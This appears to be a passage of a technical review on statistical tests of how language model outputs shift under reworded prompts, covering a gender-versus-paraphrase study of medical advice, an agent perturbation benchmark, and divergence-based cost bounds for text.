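With $k = 20$, there are 190 similarities of the first kind and 400 of the second. The shuffling is needed because the measured difference is not zero even when the prompt has no effect. When Rauba and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as a doctor before a health question, the difference was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not significant. When they told it to act as a comedian, the difference was 0.32, which was significant.

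The choice of distance also affects which results are significant here. In a comparison of several measures, tests using energy distance gave a significant effect for all eight roles, including doctor and nurse. Tests using $W_1$ gave one for only three roles, and those using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, for two. These results do not support Rauba and colleagues' description of the decisions as consistent across measures.

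A statistically significant difference may also be unimportant, because a test with enough samples will detect almost any difference. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a small model whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, then repeated the question with the name written "R.A. Fisher". The probability of "yes" rose from 0.870 to 0.948, a TV of 0.078. One description of the experiment also changes "great" to "a great man", so the dots may not explain the whole increase.

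The test therefore compares a new prompt with a set of prompts that the user considers equivalent. It rejects only if the new prompt's probability of "yes" is far from that of every sampled prompt in the set. If equivalent prompts give 0.87, 0.91 and 0.95, a new prompt that gives 0.93 is unremarkable.

### Patient gender and paraphrases

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a patient's gender affects a model's medical advice. Swapping the gender in 919 exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answers in 14.9% of cases, while paraphrasing a single sentence changed them in 14.1%. Much of the apparent gender effect may therefore reflect the model's general sensitivity to wording.

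Their main experiment revisits an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to gender and writing style. For each of 100 patient descriptions, the model answers yes or no to three questions: whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needs resources such as a lab test. Yang and colleagues edited the descriptions in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", or adding colourful language.

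For every edit, a language model also wrote a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the tokens. This matching is necessary because longer edits have larger effects. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers to the first question, while those that changed 60% of the tokens changed 14% of the answers.

The experiments used two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and five measures of how much the output changed. Some measures count changed answers, and others, including KL, compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The probability-based measures can detect changes that the counts miss. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, TV is 0.10, but the most likely answer is still "yes". Simulations confirmed that the probability-based measures found real effects far more often than the answer counts did.

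Combining four edits, three questions, five measures and two models gives 120 tests. After a correction for the number of tests, only five showed a larger effect than the matched paraphrase. All five were for colourful language on the smaller model, and none involved gender. Compared with sampling variation alone, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect, but 12 of those effects disappeared in the comparison with paraphrases.

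Two checks suggest that the method works. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than paraphrasing did. Making the patient a year older had almost no effect on the answers.

Finding no significant effect is still weak evidence that gender doesn't matter. With 100 patients, the tests can miss small effects, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning inflates the change that a gender swap has to exceed. The comparison also ignores the direction of a change. Paraphrases may shift answers in both directions, so that the shifts cancel out, while a gender swap could cause shifts of the same size that always go in one direction.

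Yang and colleagues separately tested whether changing gender shifts answers in a consistent direction, by asking another model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This rarely changed the answer, because the log-odds were usually far from zero, but the bias was clear. A model that changes 14% of its medical answers after a paraphrase also has a reliability problem, even if changing gender affects its answers no more than rewording does.

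### Agents that use tools

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much agents' scores fall when their inputs are perturbed. It tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, one of professional work and one of tool use, after removing, adding or falsifying information in the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. Average scores fell by 22% on the professional-work benchmark and 26% on the tool-use benchmark. On the professional-work benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0.

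Many of these edits change what the agent should do. For example, if an edit removes a necessary number from the request, the agent should ask for it, and would fail if it acted as before. In a closer look at one model, a false description of a tool lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. The tool still ran, and no error message alerted the agent to the mistake.

### Which cost bounds transfer

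TV bounds need only bounded costs, so they apply to text. A response has a last token and usually no discounting, which would make the factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ infinite. Qi and colleagues derive versions that use the number of tokens $T$ instead. If a response has a cost between 0 and 1 and the TV at each token is at most $d$, the coupling argument gives

$$\text{cost gap} \le 1-(1-d)^T.$$

KL can give a better bound for long responses, because the KL between two distributions over whole responses is the sum of the expected KLs at each token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to compare two versions of a model during training. If the KL at each token is at most $\delta$, Pinsker's inequality gives

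$$\text{cost gap} \le \sqrt{T\delta/2}.$$

For 4,096 tokens and $\delta = 0.0001$, this bound is 0.45. Converting $\delta$ to a total variation distance at each token and then applying the coupling bound gives almost exactly 1.

Such small divergences are plausible between two versions of a model with the same prompt, but rewording a prompt can have a much larger effect. In the RA Fisher example, the KL for the one-word answer is 0.044. If every token changed that much, the KL bound on TV would reach 1 after about 45 tokens. TV bounds are therefore useful for short answers, such as yes or no, but seldom for long ones.

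The $W_1$ bounds also require a Q-function that is Lipschitz in the action. This condition is meaningful for a robot, although it often fails. Text has no accepted distance in which small changes have small consequences. For example, adding "not" to an instruction changes one word and can reverse the outcome.

Certificates also need a known set of perturbations. CertVLA uses the patches that fit in a given square, and a range of camera angles would be another such set. Policy smoothing does not need a Lipschitz Q-function, but its perturbation budget is the length of a vector, which is not defined for a paraphrase. Acharyya and colleagues leave it to the user to define which prompts are equivalent. One can test every prompt on a finite list, but the result does not cover wordings missing from the list. People may also disagree about which prompts belong on it. Yang and colleagues point out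 that a small change of wording in a medical description can make a patient seem less reliable or a different diagnosis more plausible.
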